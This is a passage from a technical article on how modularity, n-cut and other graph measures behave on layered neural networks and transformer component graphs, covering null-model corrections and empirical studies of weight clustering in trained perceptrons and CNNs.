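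Several rows of the table express the same fact, that the graph has no directed cycles. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) lists four equivalent conditions for this: every strongly connected component is a single node, some power of the adjacency matrix is zero, the matrix has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) of zero, and the nodes can be ordered so that all the matrix's nonzero entries lie above the diagonal. The single-node components and zero eigenvalues of a perceptron are therefore the same finding, and a study that presents them as two is counting its acyclicity twice.

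Layering also fixes density, degree and path length if the graph includes every weight as an edge. With 12 wide layers of equal size, for example, two units are about 4.1 steps apart on average, ignoring direction, compared with about 1.85 in a random graph of the same density. Dropping weak weights from the graph makes these three measures depend on training. It doesn't change the values in the table, except that a random walk may get stuck early at a unit that has lost all its outgoing edges.

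### Eigenvalues and random walks

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A short argument shows why every eigenvalue of a 12-layer network is zero. The entries of Aᵏ, the adjacency matrix multiplied by itself k times, count the paths of k steps between each pair of nodes. The longest path has 11 steps, so A¹² contains only zeros. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Av = λv, and applying the matrix 12 times gives

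A¹²v = λ¹²v = 0,

so λ must be 0. *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (2023) proves the same for weighted graphs, which means that training cannot change the result. By contrast, one directed cycle in an unweighted graph is enough to bring the spectral radius to at least 1. With weights, the size of the loop's effect matters too: the two-neuron loop that Borst analysed has the eigenvalues √(ab) and −√(ab).

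In brain models, the spectral radius can help show whether activity dies away or grows. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) relates it to the stability of simulated networks of 128 nodes. The spectral radius does not measure how strongly a layered network amplifies its input. A chain of 12 linear units with a weight of 2 on each of its 11 connections has a spectral radius of 0, yet it multiplies its input by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

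Eigenvector centrality also fails on a strictly layered network, because the eigenvalues are all zero. This measure of importance gives each node a score proportional to the sum of the scores of the nodes that point to it. If every unit starts with a score of 1 and repeatedly takes the sum of its predecessors' scores, the input layer drops to 0 in the first round, the second layer drops to 0 in the second, and after 12 rounds every score in a 12-layer network is 0.

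Community detection with eigenvectors still produces an answer. Leicht and Newman add the matrix of differences between actual and expected edges to its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The sum is symmetric and generally has nonzero eigenvalues. The signs of the entries in its leading eigenvector divide the nodes into two groups.

Strict layering causes more trouble for flow-based methods. They send a random walker along the arrows and look for groups of nodes in which it stays for a long time. They need a stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the walker spends at each node. *Community detection and role identification in directed networks* (2015) explains that such a distribution is guaranteed if every node can be reached from every other and the walk does not cycle with a fixed period. In a 12-layer network, the walker reaches the output layer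 within 11 steps, and no arrows lead out of that layer.

The usual remedy is teleportation, which *Modular decomposition of Markov chain* (2019) applies to networks of the mouse brain. The walker jumps to a random node with a small probability at each step, and always jumps from a node without outgoing arrows. This makes the calculation possible, but in a layered network it also determines much of the result. The formulas in *Ranking and clustering of nodes in networks with smart teleportation* (2011) show that the stationary distribution depends on the probability of a jump. In a network of 12 equal layers, the output layer gets 5.7 times as many visits as the input layer if that probability is 15%, and 9.2 times as many if it is 5%. These ratios are the same for any trained weights, because a walker that does not jump always moves to the next layer.

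Flow-based methods may also find no communities where modularity finds strong ones. *The map equation* (2009) scores a division by the number of bits needed to describe a random walk on the network, and fewer bits are better. One of its examples is a network of sources and sinks, where a walker cannot get far by following the arrows. The description took 3.93 bits with the network undivided and 4.58 bits with a division whose modularity was 0.55, so the undivided network scored better.

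### Twelve layers without modules

Modularity can be high in a layered network even when the network has no functional modules. One example is a network of 12 equally wide layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with the same weight. No unit differs from any other in its layer, so the network has no functional modules. This example doesn't come from a published study, but readers can check it with the formulas for Q and n-cut.

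There are 11 gaps between layers. If the total weight in each gap counts as 1, then m = 11 and 2m = 22. The first and last layers have a total degree of 1 each, and the ten layers between them have 2 each. Now cut the network into three blocks of four consecutive layers. Each block contains three gaps, so 9/11 of the weight is inside blocks. The degrees in the three blocks add up to 7, 8 and 7, so the undirected version of modularity is

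Q = 9/11 − (7² + 8² + 7²)/22² = 9/11 − 162/484 = 0.48.

The directed version counts outgoing and incoming weight separately. The blocks send 4, 4 and 3 and receive 3, 4 and 4, which gives

Q = 9/11 − (4×3 + 4×4 + 3×4)/11² = 9/11 − 40/121 = 0.49.

Bagrow (2012) writes in *Communities and bottlenecks* that researchers may assume a network is modular if its Q is above 0.25 or 0.3. This network's Q would be well above both thresholds.

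The n-cut gives a similar result. For two clusters, a cut between layers 6 and 7 severs one gap and leaves a volume of 11 on each side, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or 0.18. Splitting every layer in half instead makes two narrower networks side by side. Half of the weight in every gap then crosses between them, 5.5 in all, so the n-cut is 5.5/11 + 5.5/11 = 1.0. This division has a Q of 0.

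An algorithm that searches for a low n-cut or a high Q will therefore find stages of depth and miss side-by-side modules, such as one set of units for shape and another for colour, unless they are very strong. If two such modules each make up half of the network and a share p of the weight stays within them, the n-cut for that division is 2(1 − p). This is below 2/11 only if p is above 91%, compared with 50% by chance. Q is somewhat more sensitive because it allows more clusters, so splitting the middle of the three blocks into its side-by-side halves raises Q once p is above 76%. But cutting across depth still raises Q even if the two modules are completely separate. Dividing the network into those modules gives a Q of only 0.50, and cutting each of them in two across its depth raises that to 0.66.

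The distortion grows with the number of layers. In the same kind of network with 96 layers, the best cut across depth has an n-cut of 2/95, or 0.02, and eight blocks of 12 layers give a Q of 0.80. A researcher comparing the two networks would conclude that the deeper one is more modular, although neither has any modules.

Bagrow found similar effects in other graphs that are not usually considered modular. A large square lattice has the same structure throughout, yet cutting it in half severs few edges compared with the number inside each half, and this ratio falls as the lattice grows. In a Cayley tree, a regular branching graph, all nodes except those at the tips have the same number of neighbours. Separating the main branches of one such tree gave a Q of about 0.91. Q is high because each branch has only one edge to the rest of the tree. The branches are not communities in the usual sense,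 because all connected parts of a tree with the same number of nodes are equally dense. Most of the tree divisions were also statistically significant in Bagrow's tests.

Changing the score without accounting for the graph's form may not help. Modularity density, an alternative to Q, has the same weakness in trees. *Finding network communities using modularity density* (2016) reports that any tree with more than six nodes scores higher when split into two equal communities than when kept as one.

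### A null model that keeps the order of the layers

The high Q in the 12-layer example comes from the null model. With w units in each layer, the expected weight in the directed version is w × w/(11w²) = 1/11 from any unit that sends connections to any unit that receives them, even if the two are in the same layer, ten layers apart, or the receiver is in an earlier layer than the sender. The actual weight from a unit to each unit in the next layer is 1, which is 11 times the expected value, so any block of consecutive layers looks like a community.

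Speidel and colleagues derive a null model that keeps both the degrees and the order. They number the layers against the arrows, so that in a perceptron the output layer would be layer 1. They rejoin the ends of cut edges at random, as in the standard model, but an outgoing end may only join an incoming end in a lower-numbered layer. The derivation uses two counts for each layer s:

μ(s) = the number of edges from layer s or above to layers below s,

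λ(s) = the number of edges that pass over layer s, from above it to below it.

The difference between the two is the number of edges that start in layer s.

An incoming end at node i in layer a can connect to any of μ(a+1) outgoing ends. A node j in layer a + 1 has kⱼ(out) of these, so the incoming end joins j with probability kⱼ(out)/μ(a+1). The probability that it joins no node in layer a + 1 is λ(a+1)/μ(a+1), in which case the same reasoning applies to layer a + 2.

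For a node j in any higher layer b, we therefore multiply the probabilities of failure in all the layers between a and b by the probability of joining j in layer b. Since node i has kᵢ(in) incoming ends, the expected number of edges from j to i is

Pᵢⱼ = kᵢ(in) kⱼ(out) × [λ(a+1) × … × λ(b−1)] / [μ(a+1) × … × μ(b)].

If b = a + 1, there are no layers in between and the upper bracket is 1. If j is in the same layer as i or a lower one, Pᵢⱼ is 0. The new modularity is

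Q = (1/m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The feedforward loop, with arrows from A to B, B to C and A to C, is a convenient test. C is in layer 1, B in layer 2 and A in layer 3. Two edges end in layer 1, so μ(2) = 2, and one of them passes over layer 2, so λ(2) = 1. Two edges start in layer 3, so μ(3) = 2. The expected numbers of edges are then

B to C: 2 × 1/2 = 1,

A to B: 1 × 2/2 = 1,

A to C: 2 × 2 × 1/(2 × 2) = 1.

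All three match the real graph, because only one way of joining the ends keeps the order. The loop therefore has exactly the edges this null model predicts, so Q is 0 for any division of it.

In a strictly layered network no edge passes over a layer, so every λ is 0. The expected number of edges between units more than one layer apart is therefore also 0. For units in adjacent layers, the formula becomes

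Pᵢⱼ = kᵢ(in) kⱼ(out)/μ,

where μ is the number of edges in the gap between the two layers. In the 12-layer example this is w × w/w² = 1, exactly the real value. Every term in the sum is 0, so Q = 0 for every possible division of the units, including the three blocks that scored 0.49 before.

When connections have unequal weights, each node's summed weights replace its degrees. The expected weights in each gap between layers still add up to the actual total for that gap, so dividing the network into blocks of whole layers gives a Q of 0 whatever the network has learned. Such blocks can therefore no longer outscore side-by-side modules with a positive Q. If the network is split into two equal side-by-side halves and a share p of the weight lies within them, Q is p − 0.5, so a fairly weak split with p = 0.6 would score 0.1.

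This correction also hides real stages of depth. Suppose training makes all the weights between layers 6 and 7 a hundred times smaller than the others. The expected weights between those layers shrink by the same factor, so a cut there still has a Q of 0. Detecting such stages requires directly comparing the total weights between successive layers. Shuffling the weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did, has the same limitation because it also preserves these totals.

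### Why the correction changes little in citation networks

When Speidel and colleagues tried their method on real DAGs, it made little difference. They divided two networks of physics papers into communities in four ways, two of which ignored the direction of citations, and scored each division with the order-respecting Q. The scores ranged from 0.726 to 0.729 in a network of 30,337 papers and from 0.621 to 0.633 in one of 27,377. In both networks, a method that ignored direction scored highest. They conclude that using undirected methods on DAGs "may be practically innocuous".

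The divisions differed more than their scores did. Of the pairs of papers that shared a community in at least one of two divisions, between 28% and 64% shared one in both. The null model may not be the cause of these differences, since even repeated runs of one method can give quite different divisions with similar scores. Speidel and colleagues could calculate the exact optimum for some smaller networks, which record attacks among the ants of a colony. The undirected and order-respecting optima were the same division in a colony of 32 ants, but overlapped by only 34% in a colony of 64.

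Citation networks differ from dense layers in ways that probably explain the small effect. The layers are publication dates, and the larger network has 3,683 of them, with about eight papers each. A typical paper cites about 11 others, spread over many earlier dates. Because citations skip most layers, a cut at one date severs many of them, whereas a cut at one depth of a perceptron severs only the connections between two adjacent layers. The expected number of citations between two particular papers is also tiny. It averages about 0.0004 under the standard null model and remains very small for most pairs when the model accounts for order. In the 12-layer network, by contrast, accounting for order raises the expected weight between units in adjacent layers from 1/11 to 1.

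The effect of ignoring order also depends on the kind of community. In citation networks, communities tend to be topics, which last for years. If a topic has the same share of the citations at every date, the share expected within it is the same whether or not the null model preserves the order of the papers. For the best division of the larger network, Q falls only from 0.733 to 0.729 with the order-respecting model. A block of consecutive layers is the opposite case because it contains all of some layers and none of the others. Speidel and colleagues did not test dense layered networks, so their reassuring result should not be applied to perceptrons.

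### Block-corrected modularity

Later work found that even in citation networks the choice of null model can matter a great deal. Narimanzadeh, Hiraoka and Kivelä (2025), in *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection*, start from blocks that are already known, such as years of publication or, in a neural network, layers. If node i is in block r and node j in block s, the expected number of edges from i to j is

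Pᵢⱼ = [kᵢ(out)/Kᵣ(out)] × [kⱼ(in)/Kₛ(in)] × Lᵣₛ.

Here Lᵣₛ is the actual number of edges from block r to block s, Kᵣ(out) is the number that leave block r, and Kₛ(in) is the number that arrive in block s. The formula distributes the Lᵣₛ edges among the nodes of the two blocks according to their degrees. The null model then includes the structure that the blocks produce, so only the remaining structure can raise Q.

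In a strictly layered network, every edge that leaves one layer arrives in the next, so K(out), K(in) and L are equal for adjacent layers. The formula then reduces to kᵢ(out) kⱼ(in)/L, which is the order-respecting model. The 12-layer example therefore also has a Q of 0 under this model.

The two models differ when edges can skip layers. In the order-respecting model, edges become exponentially rarer as they span more layers, while the block-corrected model keeps the observed counts. Among recent citations, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found more long spans than an exponential decline would produce.

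A known attribute can hide an unknown one. One of the paper's examples divides 180 nodes into two groups by a known attribute, and again into two groups by an unknown attribute that is independent of the first. Both attributes affect which nodes connect. With the example's values, the formulas give a directed modularity (Q) of 0.47 for the known groups and 0.45 for the unknown ones, so a search for the highest Q would return the known groups. Under the block-corrected model, the known groups score approximately 0 and the unknown ones still score 0.45.

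They also generated networks with 200 time layers of 200 nodes each and two planted communities that ran through all the layers. Each node had on average eight edges to its own community and four to the other. Every method had to find exactly two communities. The directed version of Q recovered the planted communities no better than chance and instead separated older nodes from younger ones, much like splitting a network by depth. The order-respecting version worked when long edges were rare, but its accuracy dropped sharply as they became more common, and it began to assign whole groups of layers to one community or the other. The block-corrected version found the planted communities regardless of how common long edges were.

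Narimanzadeh and colleagues also tested a 12-layer network in which edges joined adjacent layers and also joined the first layer to the last. They compared the planted communities with a deliberately wrong division that grouped the first quarter of the layers with the last quarter. When the planted communities were weak, the wrong division scored higher on both of the other versions of Q. On the block-corrected version, the planted communities scored higher in every case.

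Evidence from real data is less direct. Narimanzadeh and colleagues built 13,361 citation networks, each from two scientific subfields, and tested how well the two DAG-aware methods recovered the subfields. The block-corrected method's advantage grew as the subfields became more distinct. However, the database's classifier uses citations to assign papers to subfields, so the labels are not an independent standard.

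Either correction works for a plain perceptron. Block correction is safer for networks with skip connections, because an engineer can freely choose how long those connections are. It would matter even more for a transformer graph that connects every part to every later part.

### Grouping units within a layer

Both corrected versions of Q still detect groups of units that connect to one another, but the most similar nodes in a DAG are often not connected. Vasiliauskaite and Evans (2019), in *Making Communities Show Respect for Order*, give the example of the papers that proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964. Brout and Englert published in August and Higgs in October, but neither paper cites the other. The papers are similar because they draw on the same earlier work and the same later papers cite them.

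In this method, a community must be an antichain, a set of nodes with no path between any two of them. The method groups nodes that share more predecessors, or more successors, than expected. Its score is called siblinarity, by analogy with siblings in a family tree, who belong to the same generation and share parents.

On a small lattice with one dimension for time and one for space, ordinary modularity produced communities that were close together in space but spread over several time layers. Sorting the nodes by their longest path from the start produced groups that were close together in time but spread out in space. Siblinarity produced groups that were close together in both. In simulated citation networks of 5,000 papers, each of its groups also came largely from a single field.

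Siblinarity can never mix the layers of a perceptron, but its null model doesn't account for them. In the 12-layer example, units share successors only with units in their own layer, while the null model spreads the expected overlap over all 11 layers that have successors. Two units therefore count as similar if they share more than about 1/11 of the average number of successors in their layer. With no modules present, the method returns whole layers, which is sensible. But it would also merge two real modules that each fill half a layer, unless about 98% of the connections stayed within the halves. Vasiliauskaite and Evans provide a setting that multiplies the expected overlap, and setting it to 11 would remove the bias in this example.

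Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, designed a community detection method for perceptrons. They point out that nearly all such methods assume more edges within communities than between them, which can't hold for units in the same layer because they have no edges between them. Their method first drops weights below a threshold. It then assumes that all units in a community have the same probability of connecting to any given unit in the layer before or after. Starting from initial guesses, it alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating which community each unit belongs to, until the two are consistent. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) extends the method with separate probabilities for positive and negative weights, so it can separate a unit that excites a target from one that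 inhibits it.

Researchers can also group units by what they do instead of by their connections. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) calculate the similarity of every pair of units in a layer, then maximise Q on the resulting table. Each table covers a single layer, so a cut across depth cannot occur.

The study compared two kinds of similarity between units. Upstream measures record whether two units respond together, or are sensitive to the same changes in the input. Downstream measures record whether two units affect the output in similar ways, or whether the effect of one on the network's error depends on the other. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters from upstream measures had little in common with those from downstream measures. Even within one layer, then, there may be no single correct division into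 modules, and a researcher has to decide whether to group units by what drives them or by what they affect.

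## What did clustering find in trained layered networks?

Filan and colleagues found that trained perceptrons usually divide into clusters a little more cleanly than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. Most of their perceptrons had 784 inputs (one per pixel), four hidden layers of 256 units, and 10 outputs. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

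The clusters come from spectral clustering, which approximately minimises the n-cut. It starts from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The 12 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each unit 12 coordinates, and the k-means algorithm then sorts units with similar coordinates into 12 clusters.

Suppose we pick one of the 12 clusters at random, then one of its edge ends, with heavier edges more likely to be picked. The n-cut divided by 12 is the chance that the edge leaves the cluster. Before training, the perceptrons had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so the chance was about 86%. The table gives averages over five networks trained on digits. Pruning removes the smallest weights, here up to 90% of them. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and L1 and L2 are penalties on large weights.

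| Training | n-cut of network | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 and pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut of the networks and of their copies by similar amounts, so most of its effect comes from having fewer weights. Dropout widens the gap between the networks and their copies. Even with both pruning and dropout, an edge has a 70% chance of leaving its cluster, compared with 77% in the copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

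The shuffled baseline can also fail, as it does in the L1 row. L1 training leaves few large weights, and shuffling them probably produces small fragments with almost no connection to the rest of the network. Such fragments count as very clean clusters, so the n-cut of 2.72 doesn't mean that shuffling created modules. Filan and colleagues saw similar fragments in some networks trained with L2, and retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

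Results for convolutional networks were mixed. The nodes in these graphs are channels, each of which produces one feature map. Small convolutional networks trained on digits without a weight penalty were no more clusterable than their copies, and pruning made them less clusterable than the copies. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was reliably more clusterable than its copies only after both dropout and pruning.

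### What shuffling does to the depth effect

Shuffling preserves the total weight between two layers, so a cut along the boundary between them severs the same weight in a network and in all its shuffled copies. Each side of the cut also has the same volume in every graph, so the n-cut is identical. The 12-layer example without modules would therefore score no better than its copies, despite its low n-cut. A network can score better than its copies only if the division splits layers.

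However, the algorithm may still split the network by depth and miss real side-by-side modules. This probably happened when Filan and colleagues asked for two clusters instead of 12. They trained 40 pruned perceptrons, with and without dropout, and compared each with 320 copies. None was significantly clusterable, and the average n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the networks and the copies.

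They conclude only that their results may not hold for very small numbers of clusters. The sizes of the layers suggest an explanation, although this is an inference. If the average absolute weight is the same between every pair of adjacent layers, the best cut across depth comes between the first and second hidden layers. It severs 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections, and its n-cut is

65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34,

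close to the observed values. Splitting every layer in half at random would give 1.0, and shuffled copies have no modules that could bring this down to 0.33. The algorithm therefore almost certainly cut across depth in the copies, and the trained networks' nearly identical scores suggest that it did the same there. The result is no evidence that these perceptrons lack two side-by-side modules.

With four clusters, the same calculation gives about 2.5 for the best division into whole layers. One cut across depth, followed by a random split of each side, gives about 2.3, so splitting layers now scores better. Most networks did score better than all their copies with four clusters, and nearly all did with seven or ten. With twelve clusters, some layers must be split, because these networks have only six layers, including the inputs and outputs.

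Filan and colleagues also tested six much deeper networks, which have enough layers for 12 clusters to be spread across their depth. Other researchers had trained these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Filan and colleagues compared each network with 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 |
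| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 |

Each of the six networks was more clusterable than at least 99 of its copies. The n-cut of ResNet-50 is little more than half that of ResNet-18, but the copies show the same drop, so the difference between the two networks comes almost entirely from architecture. Depth is a likely cause, because dividing a uniform layered network into 12 blocks of whole layers gives an n-cut of about 8.7 with 18 layers and 2.8 with 48. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception's low score to its modular design.

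Training lowered ResNet-50's n-cut by 1.4% relative to the copies. This effect is small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The copies have almost identical n-cuts, so the difference amounts to about 60 standard deviations.

The three ResNets have skip connections, so they are not strictly layered. Filan and colleagues don't explain how they represented these connections in their graphs. A follow-up study, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), treats a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each layer, which removes the link that the shared unit would create between those layers. If the earlier study did the same, its ResNet graphs left out much of what makes a residual network different, and its results provide little evidence about how skip connections affect clustering.

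### Did learning produce the clusters?

An experiment with meaningless data provides good evidence that training alone doesn't create the clusters and that learning matters, even if the network only memorises noise. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. The networks' n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks, and after pruning they matched those of their shuffled copies (9.34 and 9.33). With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label. All ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, with averages of 8.75 and 9.15.

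Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they placed two narrowed digits side by side in one image and used the last digit of their sum as the label. A network could process each digit separately before combining the results. In the control images, both digits were the same and the label was that digit. After pruning, the networks that added digits had n-cuts 0.72 below their copies, compared with 0.11 for the control. When clothing images replaced the digits, the two tasks gave similar results (0.41 for addition and 0.35 for the control).

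Another test mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines. If networks used separate parts for the two kinds of picture, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either kind alone. Its n-cuts were between the two. Filan (2024) concludes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that no simple theory predicts which datasets lead to clusters.

Clusters can also be left over from the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags before training, then multiplied weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights by 0.6. After training and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, and accuracy on digits was still 98%. This gap is far larger than any in ordinary training. A lower n-cut than the shuffled copies shows that the weights are not arranged at random, but finding out whether learning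 created the arrangement requires comparing the trained network with the same network before training.

The n-cut also depends on details that don't affect what a network computes. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the graph's edge weights and can change the best clusters. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training could otherwise have reduced the score by rescaling units.

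Full shuffling also evens out differences between strong and weak units, so those differences might partly explain why a network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies. A stricter shuffle moved only the nonzero weights, which preserved each unit's number of connections. In the examples that Filan and colleagues show, pruned perceptrons were also more clusterable than these copies. Unequal numbers of connections therefore can't explain the whole difference, though unequal strengths might still explain some of it.

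### Grouping the units of one layer

The method of Watanabe and colleagues avoids cuts across depth by forming separate communities in each layer, grouping units with similar connections to the layers before and after. They tested it on a problem with a known answer. They merged inputs and outputs from three small, independent networks into one dataset, then trained a single network with 45 units per layer on it. Their method divided the trained network into the three original parts. It still worked almost perfectly when they added up to seven links between the generating networks, but not with eight or more.

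Watanabe and colleagues also asked whether more modular networks make smaller errors on new data. Ordinary Q doesn't suit communities within a single layer, so they calculated it on a table that counts how many neighbours each pair of units shares. Across 300 training runs on data made of three independent parts, with one typical group of settings, the correlation between Q and error was −0.58, so more modular networks tended to make smaller errors. The correlation disappeared when the parts of the input were strongly dependent, and it was close to zero (−0.03) for statistics on Japanese municipalities, the only real data in the study. High modularity therefore seems to help only when the problem has separate parts. They had no statistical test for whether the communities they found were real, whereas weight clusters can be tested against the shuffled copies.

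Lange and colleagues clustered the units of a layer by what they do. They trained 270 small perceptrons on digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Dropout raised Q more than any other setting they varied, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. It raised Q because it made units into near-copies of each other, so that when one drops out, another still supplies the same information. They suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable. If so, many of the clusters in the networks of Filan and colleagues are groups of redundant units, which few engineers would call modules.

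Lange and colleagues also question the null model they use in Q. It assumes that edges are joined at random, but similarities are not edges, and it is unclear how much similarity between groups of units should count as surprising. They therefore compared their results with 500 untrained networks as well. Clusters based on different upstream measures, which record what drives a unit, agreed only after training. For downstream measures, which record what a unit affects, much of the agreement was already present in untrained networks, so learning can't have produced it.

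The three studies used different networks. One way to compare their methods is to consider what each would probably find in the same perceptron, such as the one that adds two digits:

- Spectral clustering with two clusters would probably separate early layers from late ones. With 12 clusters it would find smaller groups, some of which would span adjacent layers. Hod and colleagues trained networks on this task and found that almost all the weight clusters they examined in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one side of the image.
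- The method of Watanabe and colleagues should find left-digit and right-digit communities in the early layers, provided that training makes the weights between the two sides small enough to fall below its threshold. It would show how communities in successive layers connect, but it would never put two layers in one community.
- Upstream similarity should also separate the two digits, since Filan and colleagues chose them independently.
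- Downstream similarity might not. Every answer depends on both digits, and the effect of a unit that detects a 3 on the left depends on the digit on the right. Units for different sides could therefore end up in the same cluster.

These predictions follow from how the methods work, and only the result for first-layer weight clusters comes from an experiment.

### Do the clusters have functions?

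Separate groups of weights need not have separate functions. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman in which modules did not always have separate functions, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse. Researchers can test for a function by lesioning a cluster (removing its units) and measuring how much accuracy falls.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes such a test on one perceptron trained on images of clothing and divided into ten clusters. The researchers removed each part of a cluster that lay in a single layer, and compared the effect with removing 100 random groups of the same size from that layer. Removing some parts reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of the random groups did. Many other parts were very small or made little practical difference when removed.

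The same study removed important parts in pairs, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer. If removing the later part does no further damage once the earlier one is gone, the later part probably got all its useful information from the earlier one. By this reasoning, parts of the same cluster in different layers passed information to each other, as one would expect of a real module. This is evidence that a cluster can work as a unit across layers, but it comes from a single network.

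Hod and colleagues ran the first kind of test on more networks, comparing each part of a cluster with 19 random groups. Their main measure shows whether unusually many parts rank near the top. It is 0.98 by chance, and it ranged from 1.29 to 2.54 across the five kinds of network they lesioned when they clustered the weights of a whole network at once. By a second measure, which compares the typical part with the average random group, the parts were more important than random groups in the digit perceptron and VGG-16, but less important in the small convolutional network, the CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-18.

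Clustering therefore finds some groups that matter a great deal and many that matter less than a random group. Filan writes in his thesis that removing clusters damages accuracy more than removing random groups. This is true of an unusually large number of clusters, but not of the typical cluster in most of these networks.

The clusters also did not specialise in particular classes. If one cluster recognised cats and another trucks, removing either would reduce performance on some classes much more than others. In all five kinds of network, the damage from removing a typical cluster varied less between classes than the damage from removing a random group of units. Hod and colleagues found that a single image could often activate all the units of a cluster more strongly than those of a random group, so the units in a cluster probably respond to related features. This result was less consistent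 for clusters based on weights than for clusters based on correlated activity.

A cluster of near-copies of one unit would also pass the same test. Hod and colleagues argue that copies are not the whole explanation, partly because networks trained without dropout or weight penalties, which should contain fewer copies, also had important and coherent clusters. That evidence is hard to use because the paper reports identical numbers for those networks in its lesion tests and its image tests, so at least one set must be a mistake.

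Hod and colleagues analysed every cluster one layer at a time, so their tests don't show whether a cluster's parts in different layers work together. They also clustered each layer separately, using only its connections to adjacent layers, and found no clear difference in the results. Most of the evidence that weight clusters have functions therefore concerns groups within a layer and doesn't depend on communities spanning several layers.

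A later paper listed by MATS, a research programme in AI safety, describes pretrained models as "highly unclusterable". That description is compatible with the earlier findings, since a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies even if most of its weight runs between clusters. The paper penalises interactions between clusters during training, and reports that the resulting clusters learn different, smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The weight clusters that Hod and colleagues found after ordinary training showed no such division by class.

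## What does the residual stream do to a transformer's wiring graph?

A transformer's parts pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so it has no obvious wiring graph like a perceptron's, in which units are nodes and weights are edges. A researcher has to choose the nodes before drawing a graph, and that choice determines most of the graph's statistics.

### Components as nodes

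The usual choice is the component graph. With 12 equal components, such as the blocks of a small model, it has an edge for each of the 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs of earlier and later components. This makes it a complete DAG, with a density of 1. The table compares it with the earlier example of a 12-layer perceptron without modules.

| Statistic | 12 uniform perceptron layers | Complete DAG of 12 components |
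|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0 | 0 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 1 |
| Average path length, ignoring direction | About 4.1 | 1 |
| Small-world index | 0 | 1 |
| Undirected Q | 0.48 (three blocks) | 0 at most |
| Directed Q | 0.49 (three blocks) | 0.10 (two halves) |
| n-cut of two halves | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Order-respecting Q | 0 | 0 |

The two networks differ in clustering and path length about as much as they could, although neither has learned anything. The small-world index of 1 is also uninformative, as it is for any graph this dense.

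Communities across depth, which were prominent in the perceptron, nearly vanish. Dividing the graph between the sixth and seventh components cuts 36 of the 66 edges. Every division into two groups has the same n-cut, 12/11, so minimising n-cut cannot identify a best one. The other 30 edges, 45% of the total, lie within the two halves, compared with 50% expected under the undirected null model, so Q is −0.05. Q is also negative for every other division, except for putting all the nodes in a single group, which gives 0.

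The directed version of Q still finds a trace of depth. The first six components send 51 edges and receive 15, and the last six send 15 and receive 51, so

Q = 30/66 − (51×15 + 15×51)/66² = 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

As the number of components grows, this value approaches 0.125 but never exceeds it, whereas the layered example with 96 layers had an undirected Q of 0.80. Under the null model of Speidel and colleagues, which keeps the order of the nodes, the expected number of edges between every pair of components is exactly one, so Q is 0 for any division.

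The graphs of real models come close to the complete DAG. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components and edges that carries out one task. Researchers often test it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) lists 32,491 edges in this model's graph. The rules in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) explain this number. A head receives edges from everything in earlier layers. An MLP also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output node receives edges from everything before it.

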